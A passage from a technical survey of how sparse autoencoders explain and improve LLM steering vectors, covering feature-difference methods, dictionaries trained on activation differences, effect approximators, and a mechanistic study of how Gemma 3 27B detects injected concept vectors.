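where $\Delta f$ is the difference between the average feature activations and $\Delta\varepsilon$ the difference between the average errors. The decoder's bias cancels, but the errors need not. A search of the finished vector has only one residual, and it chooses the features to make that residual small. Here nothing keeps $\Delta\varepsilon$ small compared with $v$.

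Suppose the error makes up 10% of an activation's variance, within the 1 to 15% range that Ferrando and colleagues cite. If the activation lies 10 units from the centre, its error is about 3.2 units long, and the difference between two unrelated errors of that size is about 4.5 units. A steering vector of length 4 would be shorter than the error in its own decomposition.

In practice the error should be smaller than that. Matched prompts share most of their content, so their errors should be similar and partly cancel, and averaging over 100 pairs makes the random part ten times smaller. But averaging does not shrink errors that recur on every positive prompt, such as those caused by the dictionary having no feature for the concept. In the wedding experiment, leaving out $\Delta\varepsilon$ made the vector clearly worse at medium strengths.

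Thresholds cause a subtler distortion. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 5, and its input is 4.9 on the negative prompt and 5.1 on the positive one. The encoder outputs 0 and 5.1, so an input difference of 0.2 becomes a difference of 5.1 in the list. A feature whose input rises from 1 to 4 is missing from the list because it stays below the threshold. Averaging over many prompts reduces this distortion, but the coefficients still only imperfectly measure how much of each feature the vector contains.

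Averaging also produces a long list of features. Only a small share of features is active on any one token, but every feature that is active anywhere in the prompts has a nonzero average. Methods that build steering vectors from these differences therefore need a rule for which features to keep, and the simplest is to keep those with the largest differences. In *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, the two features with the largest differences were refusal features that two search algorithms had also found.

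### Steering with selected differences

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, average each feature's activation over all tokens of the positive examples and of the negative examples, then take the difference. They discard every feature that is active on more than 1% of ordinary tokens, because these tended to dominate the difference without being specific to the task. They also discard features that respond most strongly to the marker that opens every text. Finally, they keep a fixed number of the remaining features with the largest positive and largest negative differences.

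The result is a list of desired feature changes. Soo and colleagues use an effect approximator, rather than decoding the list, to find a vector that should produce these changes. The approximator is a linear formula that predicts how an added vector will change feature activations.

They tested the method at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on nine goals, including anger, praise, weddings and writing in French. For each goal, the model completed the words "I think" 100 times, and GPT-4o mini rated the behaviour and the coherence of each text. The final score multiplies the two ratings after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. The averages over the nine goals were:

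| Vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| Direction of one hand-picked feature | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Effect approximator, aiming at that one feature | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Effect approximator, aiming at the filtered differences | 0.470 | 0.398 |

Comparing the last two rows is most informative because they differ only in the target. Replacing one hand-picked feature with a filtered list raised the score by 0.105 in the smaller model and 0.051 in the larger one. Some of this gain may come from tuning, since Soo and colleagues chose the numbers of positive and negative features by trying many combinations. The gain over the mean-difference vector is larger, but it combines the effects of the feature list and the approximator.

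The filtered list was best for eight of the nine goals in Gemma 2 2B, but for only four in the larger Gemma 2 9B, where the plain mean-difference vector was best for anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories. With every method, including filtering, the model's predictions of ordinary text began to get markedly worse at about the same steering strength.

These scores measure how well the new vector steers. They are weak evidence about what the mean-difference vector contains, because the filters remove some of its contents. A feature that is active on 2% of tokens may well be part of the mean-difference vector and contribute to its side effects.

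Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, make smaller changes to the original. In their first version, they kept the features with the largest absolute differences, set the others to zero, and added the reconstruction error back. If $S$ is the set of kept features and $d_i$ their directions, a mean-difference vector becomes

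$$v_{2025} = \sum_{i \in S} \Delta f_i\, d_i + \Delta\varepsilon.$$

This removes only the parts the dictionary explains with minor features and keeps the error, which is whatever the dictionary fails to explain. It is a cautious choice, since the error may contain a part of the concept that has no feature.

In the version they published in 2026, Zhao and colleagues amplify the selected features instead of removing the rest. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, which uses the method as a baseline, gives a formula in which the selected activations are multiplied by a factor $m$ and everything else stays the same. Before the final rescaling, this amounts to

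$$v_{2026} = v + (m - 1) \sum_{i \in S} \Delta f_i\, d_i.$$

The new vector is the original plus more of the selected features. Suppose the original has 4 parts anger and 2 parts exclamation marks. Amplifying anger fivefold gives 20 parts anger and 2 parts exclamation marks, so the unwanted exclamation-mark component remains but makes up a smaller share of the vector. Zhao and colleagues report that the published method raised steering success by 4 to 16% on six difficult concepts, for both mean-difference vectors and vectors from linear classifiers.

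The selection rule can't tell an intended difference from a stray one, however. According to the same formula, it scores each feature by the absolute difference between its averages, divided by the sum of its variances on the two sets:

$$s_i = \frac{|\Delta f_i|}{V_{+,i} + V_{-,i}}.$$

A feature scores highly if it differs consistently, so the method may amplify the punctuation if every angry prompt ends in exactly one exclamation mark while the anger varies from prompt to prompt.

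A third version, another baseline in *Information-Theoretic Design*, keeps the largest positive and largest negative differences, sets the rest to zero, and decodes the result. The steering vector is then a signed sum of known features, with no reconstruction error and no effect approximator. If it steers as well as the mean-difference vector, those features are enough to produce the behaviour.

That paper compared this version with Zhao and colleagues' method and a new method of its own. Each used ten features to try to make Llama 3.1 8B respond safely to 100 jailbreak prompts. The new method had the highest overall scores. It selects the features expected to shift the model's activity most strongly towards that of harmless responses. These weren't simply the features whose frequency differed most between harmful and harmless responses. Of the top ten, four responded to safety-related content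 or to phrases that signal compliance or refusal. The other six mostly responded to phrases that manage a conversation, such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". The largest differences between two sets of prompts are therefore not always the most useful for steering, even when the encoder measures them correctly.

### Learning a dictionary from differences

All of these methods depend on an existing dictionary, so they can't identify a concept that it lacks. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) train a new dictionary on differences between pairs of texts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each of its directions corresponds to a single concept.

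The pairs don't have to be carefully matched. In one example, a "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes an "ugly grey round metallic frame". The descriptive adjective, the colour and the texture change, while the shape and the object stay the same. Nobody has to label these changes, because the autoencoder receives only the difference between the final-layer activations at the last token of each text.

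The proof rests on four assumptions:

1. An activation is a linear function of the concepts in the text. If $A$ is the matrix of concept directions, then a difference in activations is $A\,\delta$, where $\delta$ lists how much each concept changes. Concepts that stay the same drop out.
2. The directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, meaning that no combination of the others can replace any of them. There can therefore be no more varying concepts than the activation has dimensions.
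3. The pairs are diverse enough that any change in the varying concepts can be written as a weighted sum of changes that occur in the pairs. The pairs need not contain every combination themselves.
4. Concepts do not always change together. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must between them change all the others. The sizes of the changes must also vary freely, and not keep to fixed ratios.

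The autoencoder is simpler than an ordinary one. Its encoder and decoder are both linear apart from constant terms, with no function $\sigma$ to remove negative numbers, so the coefficient for anger can be negative if anger falls from one text to the next. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of nonzero coefficients.

Joshi and colleagues first show that without this limit, perfect reconstruction guarantees only that the learned directions are some invertible mixture of the true ones. The decoder equals $A_V L$, where $A_V$ holds the directions of the varying concepts and $L$ can be any invertible matrix.

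Such a mixture is useless for steering one concept at a time. Let $a$ be the direction for anger and $e$ the direction for exclamation marks, and suppose the autoencoder learns

$$q_1 = a + e, \qquad q_2 = a - e.$$

It can reconstruct the anger vector perfectly, because $4a + 2e = 3q_1 + q_2$. But adding $q_1$ to make a model angrier would also add exclamation marks, and adding $q_2$ would remove them. In general, adding the $k$-th learned direction changes every concept $j$ by $L_{jk}$. Undoing the mixture would require pairs in which only a single known concept changes, and the method was meant to avoid needing such pairs.

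The limit on nonzero coefficients rules out the mixed directions. A pair that differs only by 4 units of anger needs one coefficient with the directions $a$ and $e$, but two with the mixed ones, since $4a = 2q_1 + 2q_2$. Joshi and colleagues prove that, under all four assumptions, any set of directions that mixes concepts needs more coefficients on average than the correct directions. The best solution therefore has one direction per varying concept. The directions' order, scale and names remain unknown, but a researcher can steer with each one and see what changes.

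The example also shows why the fourth assumption is necessary. If anger and exclamation marks always increased by the same amount, $q_1$ alone would describe every pair and would be the sparser choice. The assumption is a serious restriction for steering vectors. If every angry prompt has more exclamation marks than its calm partner, no pair changes anger alone, so the theorem does not apply. Training on differences can separate an intended concept from a stray one only if some pairs change one without the other.

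The assumptions allow directions to overlap heavily as long as they are linearly independent, which the guarantees for search algorithms do not. They also allow concepts to be correlated as long as the concepts sometimes change separately.

Joshi and colleagues tested how well each learned dimension tracked one labelled concept in Gemma 2 2B. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The linear classifiers in the last column had access to the labels, unlike the autoencoders.

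| Data | Trained on differences | Gemma Scope | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words translated from English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Word pairs with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is large for the two correlated concepts, as the theory predicts. It is much smaller for sycophancy, and for refusal it is well within the variation between training runs. Sycophancy and refusal are the behaviours for which people most want to explain steering vectors, and the labelled classifiers did far better on both. In one test, a learned direction for translation into French transferred well from words about occupations to words for household objects. Directions from ordinary autoencoders did no better than simple baselines in that test.

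The experiments also depart from the theorem. They penalise the total size of the coefficients instead of the number that are nonzero, and they use as many features as the activation has dimensions because nobody knows the true number of concepts. With extra features, steering became more accurate, even though the features matched the labelled concepts substantially less well. Joshi and colleagues present the results as support for the theory and call for larger evaluations.

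### Splitting one contrast into 16 directions

Hiramatsu and colleagues apply the idea directly to steering vectors, in a method they call Steering Vector Dissection. They split two contrasts, one between answers to biomedical research questions and answers to general instructions, and the other between unsafe and safe exchanges. They used 8,192 prompt-response pairs from each dataset and ran the method on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, at layers about halfway and three-quarters of the way through each model.

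A mean-difference vector is only one example, which is not enough to train an autoencoder. Hiramatsu and colleagues therefore compute a separate difference for every token in the positive responses. They search a batch of negative activations for the one with the highest cosine similarity to the token's activation, then subtract it. Several positive tokens can share the same negative match. An activation reflects both the token and its context, so if the nearest match is a similar token in a different context, the subtraction removes most of what is specific to the token and leaves the difference in context.

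The autoencoder has only 16 features, of which four are active on an average difference. Its decoder has no bias, so every reconstruction is a weighted sum of feature directions. Coefficients can't be negative, but this does less harm than in an ordinary autoencoder because every difference points from the negative response to the positive one. If the positive responses contain less of $A$, the autoencoder can learn $-A$ as a direction and give it a coefficient of 3.

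To name a direction, Hiramatsu and colleagues steer the model with it on ten general instructions and ask GPT-5.4 what changed. The name describes the direction's effect on the model's output, whereas ordinary feature names describe the texts that activate a feature. They then steer the model on 128 other instructions, and a smaller model scores how well the outputs fit the name. Finally, a panel of AI judges removes directions that are unrelated to the positive dataset, fit their names poorly or duplicate another direction.

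Between two and seven directions remained in each case. For biomedical text in Llama's later layer, they corresponded to clinical treatment, references to research, immunology and frequent use of the word "patients". The directions for the "unsafe" contrast included the refusal-like components that work against the rest of that vector.

### Do the new directions have clearer effects?

Hiramatsu and colleagues tested whether each direction has the same effect on every prompt. They steered the answers to 128 instructions, asked a model to name the most prominent concept steering had added to each, and computed the average cosine similarity between text embeddings of those names. A direction that always adds the same concept scores close to 1.

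The table gives this score for the mean-difference vector and the average score for the directions from three methods. The number of surviving directions is in brackets.

| Contrast, model and layer | Mean difference | Autoencoder | Random differences | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, Qwen, 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.209 (3) | 0.396 (4) |
| Biomedical, Qwen, 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.187 (2) | 0.452 (3) |
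| Biomedical, Llama, 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.249 (1) | 0.554 (5) |
| Biomedical, Llama, 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.389 (2) | 0.325 (1) |
| Unsafe, Qwen, 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.549 (2) | 0.384 (7) |
| Unsafe, Qwen, 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.230 (1) | 0.446 (4) |
| Unsafe, Llama, 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.276 (2) | 0.373 (4) |
| Unsafe, Llama, 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | none | 0.385 (1) |

The autoencoder's directions were more consistent than the mean-difference vector in seven of the eight cases. The biomedical vector in Qwen's later layer, for example, scored low because its effects ranged from mouse models and inflammation to blockchain payments and an attack roll with a rapier, and hardly any concept came up more than once. The autoencoder's direction for cell signalling repeatedly produced variants of that topic.

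In the exception, the mean-difference vector scored 0.504 and the autoencoder's directions averaged 0.438. That vector was labelled "unsafe" but mostly made the model write about cyberattacks, so a vector can score high on this measure by being consistent even if it doesn't match its label. The exception disappeared when Hiramatsu and colleagues repeated the procedure with a different random seed. The autoencoder's directions then averaged 0.574 and the mean-difference vector scored 0.505.

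The filter alone could have produced the improvement, since it keeps only directions whose effects fit a single name. To check, Hiramatsu and colleagues put 16 random differences from the training data through the same filter. The ones that passed beat the mean-difference vector in five of the seven cases where any passed, so filtering explains part of the improvement. The autoencoder contributed mainly by supplying more usable candidates, since 36 of its directions passed across all cases, compared with only 13 random differences. Its average was also higher in six of those seven cases.

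A harder test is to compare the autoencoder with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for finding the perpendicular directions that together capture as much of the differences as possible. SVD doesn't favor describing each difference with only a few directions, so Joshi and colleagues' argument implies that its directions should be mixtures. Yet they had a higher average consistency score than the autoencoder's in five of the eight cases. At this size, the consistency scores give no clear reason to prefer the sparse method.

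The two lists differ more in content than in score. For the "unsafe" contrast in Llama's later layer, the autoencoder gave directions for disruption, grooming, hacking and explosives, while the only surviving SVD direction added the word "online". Some of the SVD directions for biomedical text concerned climate change or neural networks. The methods also respond differently when given more features. For the "unsafe" contrast in Qwen's earlier layer, going from 16 to 128 features raised the number of surviving autoencoder directions from 7 to 33, narrowed their topics and raised their average consistency to 0.559. SVD went from 7 to 11 directions, with slightly lower consistency. This result fits the theory better, but it is a single case.

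### What a dictionary of differences gives up

Mean-difference steering vectors are similar to the new autoencoder's training data, which are differences between single tokens, but they are much shorter because averaging cancels much of what those differences contain. Hiramatsu and colleagues had to lengthen each vector before encoding it. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, which corresponds to about 92% of the squared length. This close match is unsurprising, since a mean-difference vector is roughly the average of the differences the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct.

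This description is accurate but not very sparse, as each vector activated between 9 and 14 of the 16 features. At most seven features survived the filter, so every vector contained at least two that the judges had rejected. Some of these may be duplicates or noise. Others may be what a person checking the vector would want to find, because the filter drops directions unrelated to the positive dataset. For example, a feature representing the length or layout of the answers could fail that test and still affect every steered response.

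The small dictionary also makes comparisons difficult. A large general dictionary such as Gemma Scope describes a refusal vector and a sycophancy vector with the same set of features, and anyone can look up the texts that activate each feature. The small dictionary's sixteen directions are learned from one contrast and are specific to it. They also change with the random seed. The second run on biomedical text found broadly the same topics as the first, but in Qwen's later layer it also found a direction that the judges called "fabricated factual details", which matched none of the first run's four directions. Hiramatsu and colleagues do not claim that their decomposition is the only correct one.

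AI judges named the features, tested the names and extracted the concepts used to compute the consistency scores. There were no human labels to check the judges' output against, and Hiramatsu and colleagues do not report how often the judges agreed. They used a 16-feature dictionary, even though it had the lowest consistency of the four sizes they tried, because each additional feature would have needed its own round of steering and judging.

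In principle, a dictionary trained on differences does not have to be limited to one contrast. Joshi and colleagues point out that pairs can come from any two texts in a large collection, so many vectors could be described with the same set of features. But their language experiments used small word lists and existing datasets, so it is still unclear whether directions learned from arbitrary pairs would be specific enough to describe a refusal or sycophancy vector.

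## Which later features respond to an added vector?

A decomposition describes a steering vector at the layer where a researcher adds it. Later layers process the vector together with the rest of the residual stream, and they can activate features that the vector doesn't contain. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B. A layer 12 feature activates on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its direction makes the model write the digits of years, presumably because a year usually comes next in a date. Someone who knew only the feature's name would expect the model to write about months.

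### Effect approximators

To record such effects, Chalnev and colleagues let the steered model write short continuations of a prompt. They ran the finished texts through the model up to layer 12, encoded the activation at every token and averaged the results. Subtracting the same average for texts from the unsteered model gives the vector's effect,

$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f(x)],$$

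which has one number for each of the autoencoder's 16,384 features. The encoder works on complete activations here, so its bias causes no trouble.

They measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, which were the feature directions of a larger autoencoder for the same layer. They added each one at the strength that raised the model's loss by 0.5. Then they fitted a linear map, the effect approximator:

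$$\hat{y} = vM + b.$$

The predicted change in feature $j$ is $v \cdot M_j + b_j$, where $v$ is the steering vector, scaled to length 1 and written as a row, and $M_j$ is the $j$-th column of $M$. Predicting a new vector's effects this way takes one multiplication instead of generating hundreds of texts.

The same map can be used to design a vector. Among all vectors of length 1, the one with the largest predicted effect on feature $j$ points along $M_j$. Chalnev and colleagues steer with

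$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|},$$

rescaled to length 1. The second term is meant to counteract the changes in $b$, which the map predicts for every vector. The largest of these mostly affect features that are active on a large share of tokens.

On the nine goals that Soo and colleagues later reused, these vectors averaged 0.360, compared with 0.217 for mean-difference vectors and 0.129 for single feature directions. The biggest difference was for writing about London, where the designed vector scored 0.538 and the other two scored 0.048 and 0.006.

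Apart from the correction for $b$, the formula ignores what the vector does to features other than $j$. The pseudoinverse of $M$ takes these side effects into account by giving the vector whose predicted effects come closest to changing feature $j$ alone, but vectors made this way averaged only 0.120. Chalnev and colleagues think that $M_j$ already accounts for side effects because of how they chose the strengths. Directions that disturb many features raise the loss quickly, so they added them at low strengths and recorded small effects. The fitted map therefore favours directions that disturb little else.

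In an earlier experiment on Gemma 1 2B, they collected features related to weddings in two ways. They found features for parents and siblings by looking for directions similar to a wedding feature's, and features for wedding invitations and for brides and grooms by looking for similar effects. They picked the features by hand, but the example suggests that features with similar effects can have quite different directions.

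An effect approximator predicts what the steered text will contain, but it does not identify which parts of the model read the vector. A feature for marriage can become more active because the vector triggered it, or because the model wrote "bride" ten tokens earlier. The measured features also belong to layer 12, where the vector is added. To find the parts that read the vector, researchers have to examine later layers while it is present.

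### Where a linear map fails

A linear map predicts the same effect for a vector on every prompt. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives a formula that shows when this is reasonable. Let $\phi_j(h)$ be the activation of a later feature $j$ when the residual stream at the steering layer is $h$. For a small strength $\alpha$,

$$\phi_j(h + \alpha v) - \phi_j(h) \approx \alpha\, \nabla \phi_j(h) \cdot v.$$

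For a fixed $h$, the right-hand side is linear in $v$. But the gradient $\nabla \phi_j(h)$, which measures how sensitive the later feature is to each direction, depends on $h$ and therefore on the prompt. One matrix can describe the gradients for all prompts if they are similar, but if they differ, the fitted matrix contains an average that may be wrong for every prompt.

Large strengths cause a separate problem because later features have thresholds. Suppose a feature's input is 3 below its threshold and the vector raises it by 1 per unit of strength. The feature stays inactive up to a strength of 3 and becomes active beyond that. Its gradient at zero strength is zero, so the formula predicts no effect at any strength.

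Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models to measure how much a feature's effect varies across contexts, including some where the feature was naturally strong and some where it was absent. For each context, he compared the change in the output scores with the average change for that feature. In groups of features tested on fresh text, the average absolute cosine similarity between the two changes was at least 0.80 in Pythia 70M, a very small model, and between 0.54 and 0.61 in GPT-2 small. It was about 0.2 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

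The steering strength was 1, tens of times lower than the strengths Chalnev and colleagues used at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Thresholds should matter little at that strength, so most of the variation probably comes from the prompts. This is evidence against a single linear map, at least for the output scores of the larger models.

Duan also counted how many features changed noticeably a few layers later, for example at layer 16 after steering at layer 12 in Gemma. Statistics that require no steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles those of its neighbours, partly predicted this count. The rank correlation between predicted and measured counts ranged from 0.38 in Gemma to 0.63 in Llama. These statistics can therefore give a rough estimate of how widely a vector's effects will spread, without identifying which features they will reach.

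*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* explains some of the variation between prompts. It removed single features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the output scores. Few features had effects in a consistent direction across contexts. The effects varied most for features tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The word to copy depends on the prompt, so removing such a feature lowers the score of a different word each time.

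These features still matter to the model's performance. In one task, the model had to find trigger words in a prompt and give the matching label. Removing nine features together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features of similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, but those effects usually still spanned several directions. A map from vectors to output words would describe the fact features imperfectly and the copying features hardly at all.

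### From task detection to task execution

Kharlapenko and colleagues traced how one group of features activates another in Gemma 1 2B. The task-execution features they found by cleaning task vectors at layer 12 are active on the arrow in prompts like "hot → cold, big → small". To find out what activates these features, they estimated every feature's indirect effect, which is how much switching that feature off would change the model's predictions.

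To adapt this method to the repetitive prompts, they grouped tokens by role, such as inputs, arrows and outputs, and treated a feature on arrows as separate from the same feature on outputs. They also measured the predictions for all pairs except the first. When they used only the last pair, features that copy earlier text probably obscured the ones that solve the task.

The search found task-detection features, which activate on text that completes an example of the task. Almost 97% of their activation falls on the output words, such as "cold". The antonym feature also activates in ordinary text, for example in a list of share prices where "Long Term Target" probably follows a short-term target. Steering with these features works best at layer 11, just before the task-execution features.

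A detection feature on "cold" has to influence an execution feature on a later arrow. Only attention heads move information between token positions, so the connection must pass through at least one of them. In Kharlapenko and colleagues' example of an antonym circuit, a single attention output feature does this. The information then reaches execution features in a transcoder and in the residual stream.

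To test the connection, they took the strongest detection feature and the strongest execution feature for each task. They removed the detection feature's direction, kept all the attention weights fixed, and measured how far the execution feature's activation fell. With the weights fixed, every head attended to the same tokens as before, so any fall had to come from a change in what the heads copied or in what the MLP layers computed.

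For most tasks, the execution feature became much less active. Removing a detection feature for one translation task also weakened the execution features for others, so these tasks seem to share some parts. The connection between detection and execution features was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning a verb into its "-ing" form, and the researchers don't know why.

A steering experiment further supported this. The researchers added a meaningless example, "X → Y", to a prompt and added a detection feature's direction at "Y". This made the model better at the feature's corresponding task on the next word. Adding a vector at one token can therefore influence what the model does several tokens later, through a route the model also uses for real examples.

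The pairs of features are a small part of the full mechanism. The researchers scored a set of features at 1 if it preserved the model's full performance on a task and at 0 if it did no better than an empty set. They needed about 500 nodes to reach an average score of 0.6, but only 10 to 60 when they restricted the test to layers 11 and 12. They searched only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18, partly because their estimates of indirect effects were poor in earlier layers. They also often found several features that could fill the same role, so removing one pair would not necessarily stop the model from doing the task.

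In 2024, the same researchers had already added a cleaned vector at layer 4 of Phi-3 Mini and looked at which features were strongest at layer 18. Of the top 25, 15 were also among the top 25 for an ordinary task vector taken from layer 18, including all of the first nine. The task-related features had also gained weight relative to the others. The experiment doesn't show which heads or MLP layers turned the layer 4 vector into these features.

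### Reporting an injected concept

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) contains the most detailed tracing of an added vector so far. It examines why a model can sometimes detect a steering vector added to its activations. In the prompt, Macar and colleagues tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

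Macar and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. To make a vector for a concept such as bread, they recorded the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated nouns. They did this for 500 concepts and added the vectors at layer 37 with a strength of 4, the setting at which the model most often both reported an injection and named the concept. They ran 100 trials per concept. They used another language model to grade the answers, rejecting incoherent ones and those that named the concept before reporting an injection.

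The model reported an injection in 38.2% of the trials with a vector and in none of the trials without one. The rate depended heavily on the concept. It was 100% for garlic and at least 90% for 55 concepts, but 0% for 63 others, including silk and mirrors. The trials had numbers from 1 to 10, and some higher numbers caused false reports. For instance, the words "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples.

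Macar and colleagues tested whether some concept vectors trigger reports because they happen to contain a single direction that makes the model say "Yes". They subtracted one concept's vector from another's, then injected the difference and its reverse separately. Both triggered a report for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected well, which a single direction could not explain. For concepts that it detected poorly, the figure was 3.2%.

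The direction that separates well-detected from poorly detected concepts explained 31% of the variation in detection rates across concepts, the complete concept vectors explained 44%, and the activations of 4,500 features in later layers explained 62%. These features depend on the vector, so they contain no extra information about the concept. They predict detection rates better because the later layers have done some of the nonlinear processing that a linear prediction from the vector leaves out.

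The researchers replaced the output of one MLP or attention layer at a time with its average from unsteered runs. Replacing the output of layer 45's MLP lowered detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only part whose output from steered runs significantly raised detection when they patched it into unsteered runs. Replacing whole attention layers made little difference.

### Gate features

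Macar and colleagues then looked inside the MLP layers with transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, each with about 262,000 features. They scored every feature by how strongly it favours "Yes" over "No":

$$\text{score}_f = \big(d_f \cdot (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})\big)\, A_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the direction the feature writes, $A_f$ is its activation, and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the directions that raise the output scores of the two words. They called the 200 features with the most negative scores gate candidates. The top one, feature 9959 at layer 45, is active in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no" or "a resounding NO".

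This gate is most active when there is no injection. Its activation falls as the steering strength moves away from zero in either direction, so a plot of activation against strength looks like an upside-down V. The gate normally makes the answer "No" more likely, and a strong enough injection weakens this effect.

To test this, the researchers changed a feature's activation from its current value $F$ to a target value $T$ by adding

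$$\Delta = (T - F)\, d_f$$

to the MLP layer's output. They call one use of this formula ablation, but it actually turns the gates back on. In runs with an injection, they set the gates to the values they have without one, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In runs without an injection, they set the gates to their values from steered runs. The model then reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials, even though there was none.

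The gates are therefore responsible for most of the reports, but turning them down is only partly enough to produce one. The 200 features that most strongly favour "Yes" had no noticeable effect in the same tests. So the injection seems to work mainly by weakening a default "No" rather than by promoting "Yes" directly.

The base version of Gemma 3 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant, reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not a vector had been added. Feature 9959 responded much less to injections in that version. The gate appears to develop during the later training, which also gives the model its tendency to answer "No".

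### Evidence carriers

Something must detect the vector before the gates can respond to it. A gate's activation comes from a weighted sum of its inputs followed by a threshold, so a vector that reached it unchanged would push it up in one direction and down in the other. An upside-down V requires features in between. Macar and colleagues call these evidence carriers and looked for features that met four conditions:

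1. Their activation rises with the steering strength.
2. It is correlated with detection.
3. It is correlated with naming the concept correctly.
4. The direction they write has a negative dot product with the gate's encoder row, so they push the gate's activation down.

A simplified example shows how such features can produce the upside-down V. Suppose the gate has an activation of 10 without steering. One carrier responds when the strength $\alpha$ is positive and another when it is negative, and each lowers the gate by 2 for every unit of strength:

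$$g(\alpha) = 10 - 2\max(\alpha, 0) - 2\max(-\alpha, 0) = 10 - 2|\alpha|.$$

The gate's activation is then 2 at strengths of both 4 and −4. A linear map fitted to the positive strengths would predict 18 at −4, because reversing a vector reverses its effect in a linear map. In the real model, different concepts activate different carriers, which feed into the same gates.

Some carriers respond to the injected concept. For example, when the concept is granite, one carrier at layer 38 responds to geological terms, and when the concept is constellations, another responds to astronomy. Other carriers respond to interjections and informal transitions regardless of the concept. Most of the strongest carriers are in the layers just after the injection, with a peak at layer 38, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61.

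To test whether carriers turn gates down, Macar and colleagues reset the carriers to their unsteered values for six concepts while the vector was still present. The activation of gate feature 9959 roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting only the top 5% of carriers produced a substantial increase, while resetting features with weak connections to the gate had almost no effect. The pattern was the same for two other gates.

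The carriers were selected partly because their directions push the gate down, so some increase was likely. The size of the increase is more informative because it shows that these features account for much of the injection's effect on the gate.

The link from carriers to reports is more diffuse. The researchers had to reset about 441,000 carriers, around 7% of all transcoder features in layers 38 to 61, to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Patching all of them into runs without an injection raised detection to only about 10.5%. No small group of carriers is necessary or sufficient for detection, so a short list of features that respond to the vector would be incomplete even if every feature on it was correct.

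It is also unclear why the model detects some concepts and misses others. Carriers reduce the activation of the gate, feature 9959, even for monuments, which the model never detected, but less than for well-detected concepts. Across concepts, the correlation between the gate's activation and detection is only −0.228, so the gate alone explains about 5% of the variation in detection.

### Attributing the effect to single features

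With thousands of features responding to a vector, testing each by patching would take too long. Macar and colleagues developed a faster method, steering attribution, which combines two quantities. One is how much a feature's activation changes with the steering strength $s$. The other is how much the output changes with that activation. Let $L$ be the difference between the output scores for "Yes" and "No". By the chain rule,

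$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \sum_{f} \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_f}\,\frac{\partial A_f}{\partial s} + \text{reconstruction error}.$$

The sum covers a set of features through which the whole effect must pass, such as all residual stream features at one layer across every token. No feature in the set can be downstream of another, or the sum would count the same effect twice.

Suppose raising the strength by 1 lowers a gate by 2, and each unit of the gate lowers $L$ by 0.5. The gate's contribution is (−0.5) × (−2) = 1. If a food feature rises by 10 at the same time but $L$ doesn't depend on it, its contribution is zero. Ranking features by their response to the vector would still put the food feature first.

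These derivatives change with the strength. At a strength of zero, a gate is at the peak of its upside-down V, where its slope says little about what happens at a strength of 4. The researchers therefore add up the contributions along the whole path from zero to the final strength and divide by the total change in the output, $\Delta L$:

$$N_f = \frac{1}{\Delta L}\int_0^{s} \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_f}\,\frac{\partial A_f}{\partial s'}\; ds'.$$

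The values for one such set of features and its reconstruction error add up to 1. Multiplying by one more derivative, that of a later feature's activation with respect to an earlier feature's, gives the part of the effect that passes from the earlier feature to the later one. These results can be used to draw a graph of the main routes. At each strength, calculating the contributions of all features takes about as much compute as running the model four times, however many features there are.

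The method again identified layer 45 as the most important MLP layer, with some contribution from the earlier layer 38. In the graph for bread, food features and features unrelated to the concept lead from layer 37 through evidence carriers to feature 9959, the largest gate. The graph relies on the same transcoders as the earlier tests, and the original search for gates also used their influence on "Yes" and "No", so the graph provides less independent support for the account than an entirely different method would. The patching results remain the stronger causal evidence.

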